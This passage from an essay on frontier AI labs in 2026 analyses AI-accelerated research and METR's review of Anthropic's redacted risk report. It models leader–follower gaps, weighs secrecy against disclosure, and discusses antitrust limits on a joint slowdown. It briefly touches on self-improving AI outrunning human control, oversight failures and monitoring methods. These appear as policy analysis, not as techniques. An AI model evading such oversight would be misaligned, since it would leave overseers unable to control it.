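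By the end of November the message had changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements could be true, since Google released several models between them. The October statement is better evidence because it refers to a measured index. But the measurement is Google's own, and nothing as thorough as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic supports it. If Google was still progressing at its old rate through October, then having AI write most of a company's code doesn't automatically speed up its research.

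### From a lead in months to a larger gap

It is hard to judge a gap in ability from a lag in months without knowing the leader's pace. Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the faster case used for R1. The leaders then have 3.9 times the effective compute of a follower six months behind. If their pace doubles, so that they achieve a year's growth in six months, the same lag means a factor of 15.

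Followers also learn from leaders, which works against this. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of how two countries might agree to pause AI, models both effects. In words, its equation is:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + a fixed fraction of the gap

The follower starts six months behind. Gan sets the fraction at 10.6% so that the follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower's progress slows as there is less left to learn. The six- and 12-month figures come from another group's scenario, and Gan says they don't measure real countries, let alone companies.

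In the full model, research speeds up as models improve. It is easier to see what happens with constant speeds. Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a month and the follower is six units behind. To keep up, the follower makes 0.2 units a month through its own research and 0.8 by learning from the leader, which is 13.3% of the gap. Now the leader doubles its pace. A year later:

| | Gap in units | Lag in months |
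|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader's research doubles | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| The follower's own research doubles too | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Only the leader's research doubles, and the follower learns half as much of the gap each month | 17.6 | 8.8 |

In the second row, the gap in ability has doubled but the lag in months hasn't changed. The lags of four to seven months measured for open-weight models could therefore stay steady while their users fall further behind. In the third row, the follower has doubled its research too, but it still loses ground because most of its progress came from learning, which didn't speed up.

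Only the last row bears on the redactions. A company that hides its methods better slows its followers' learning, and this matters more when the company is moving faster.

If the speed-up compounds, a lead of a few months could matter far more. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 of the 18 months, so a follower six months behind is not yet halfway when the leader finishes.

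Nobody knows whether this will happen. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year, and METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over that period. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it found. Experiments still need chips, and if Cotra is right that ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to keep improving quickly just to sustain the present pace.

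### The top companies still match one another

A company that does research at double speed for a year gains an extra year of progress. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had sped up, OpenAI should now be well behind, unless it had learned a lot from Anthropic. The two companies' recent results in theoretical computer science don't suggest such a gap.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the problem's size (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. The paper reports that Anthropic's model discovered the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

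It happened again four weeks later, on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

Google is also close to the lead. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on October 28, when only selected users could try it. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, and another Gemini model was third.

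The paired proofs aren't conclusive. OpenAI hasn't said when its model found the 3-SAT result, so the dates don't show how far one company was behind the other. One announcement can prompt a rival to publish something it already had, or to aim its agents at a problem it now knows to be solvable. A company with a real lead would also solve problems the other couldn't, and comparing only the shared results leaves those out. Still, both companies solved two of the best-known problems in the field within weeks of each other, which would be strange if one were a year ahead.

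The most likely explanation is that OpenAI has sped up too. Compute also seems to matter. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader makes up a six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of 12. The very few companies that can afford computing budgets like Anthropic's and OpenAI's seem able to keep up with one another. High replication costs have so far left a small group of companies at the frontier rather than a single one.

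### What the secrecy costs

In an outside review in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR found that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration."

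Only an outsider with access to both versions could have found that difference. Companies can easily limit or withdraw such access. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future.

Governments may also get their warning late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the old rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met that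 threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. Officials who relied on the August report would have thought they had more time.

Withholding findings also slows rivals' safety research. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the leader's rate cuts the danger at any given level of capability to 36% of what it was. The follower learns half as fast, so its danger falls only to 60%. If sharing let the follower learn at the leader's rate, its danger after a year would be 40% lower than without sharing. These numbers are assumptions, but the direction of the effect seems right, since an accident at the second company could hurt everyone however careful the first one was.

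Concentration of power is the most speculative of these harms, and could be the largest. A company that was far ahead could find flaws in everyone's software, run research programs no competitor could match and make governments dependent on it. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't object to a lead they don't know about. They would know even less if the company kept its best models for internal use, as some employees want.

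The paired proofs suggest that no single company has this kind of lead today. Governments can also still overrule AI companies when they choose to. In June, an American order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. But three companies with similar models offer little protection if their interests mostly agree, and a compounding speed-up could widen the gap between them faster than a regulator could react.

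### Would publication speed up the race?

Anthropic says it withheld the details because they would help other labs go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which could help a rival even if they contain no training recipe. A rival that learned which kind of research was producing results could drop the rest, as in the earlier example with ten research ideas. Companies with the most chips are best placed to use such hints, so publication would probably help OpenAI and Google most.

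Publishing a guide to faster research would also fit badly with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for. On September 12, while METR's team was at work, he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems."

However, Anthropic had already let METR publish the fact most likely to encourage a competitor, that AI-assisted research seems to have doubled a leading lab's pace. It also had a commercial reason to withhold the rest, since it was two weeks away from selling shares to the public. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, and only someone who had read the hidden passages could say whether each redaction was necessary.

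In Gan's model, a leader that slows down alone stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader could slow down a great deal against a poorer follower, though its lead would shrink, but much less against a rival with the same compute. Anthropic might be able to slow down alone without losing to Moonshot, but to avoid losing to OpenAI, it would probably need OpenAI to slow down too.

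### What companies could share

AI companies can publish a lot of useful information without revealing much about how to build a better model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures and plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The measurement of compute allocation is close to the one METR didn't get to check, so these evaluators' access to it would be a good test of how much Anthropic will let outsiders verify.

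A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | What a rival would gain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall speed-up and AI's share of the research | Little, now that METR's estimate is public | Everyone |
| Dates when internal models came into use | An idea of how far ahead the company is | Governments at once, everyone later |
| Incidents and failures of oversight | Little, though some details could help attackers | Governments and other developers |
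| Methods for testing and monitoring models | Usually little | Everyone |
| Forecasts, bottlenecks and progress by type of research | A guide to what to work on | Evaluators and governments, in confidence |

Some cases in the fourth row are hard to classify. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave people more control over it and also made it a much better product, so a company could honestly call the technique either safety research or a trade secret.

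Most of the dispute is about the last row. Showing this evidence to officials in confidence would warn them without showing rivals how to replicate the research. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the evidence. But each additional holder gives thieves another target, and the companies' own security standards are already too weak to stop the most capable states. Having a small group of cleared specialists read the material on Anthropic's premises would be safer than giving copies to several agencies.

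### Where antitrust law comes in

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that publishes its own safety data has made no agreement. Companies that exchange methods for testing models run some risk, mainly because they might also discuss prices or release dates. An agreement among the leading companies to improve their models more slowly is the hardest case, because customers benefit from competition largely through better products.

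Customers have an interest in whether the leading companies agree to slow down. Frontier models on OpenRouter lose market share mostly to rivals' newer models, so if the companies all slowed down, each could keep charging for its existing models for longer. Such a pact would protect their profits even if they sincerely intended it to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. They may have been talking about different things, since companies can do much safety work without an agreement but need one to slow down together. Altman has also supported giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which each company could arrange for itself.

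On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The case looks difficult to win. Executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up at the time, which seems inconsistent with a slowdown. But even a weak lawsuit may make company lawyers more cautious about what their researchers tell competitors.

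Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share incident reports and test methods. Regulators could state, for example, that companies may exchange these but must not discuss prices, customers or launch plans.

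A joint slowdown needs more than guidance. If the government set the limit, the companies would be obeying a rule that officials could change or withdraw, rather than having to negotiate one among themselves. Officials would need to know how fast each company was really moving, which is the evidence that Anthropic redacted.
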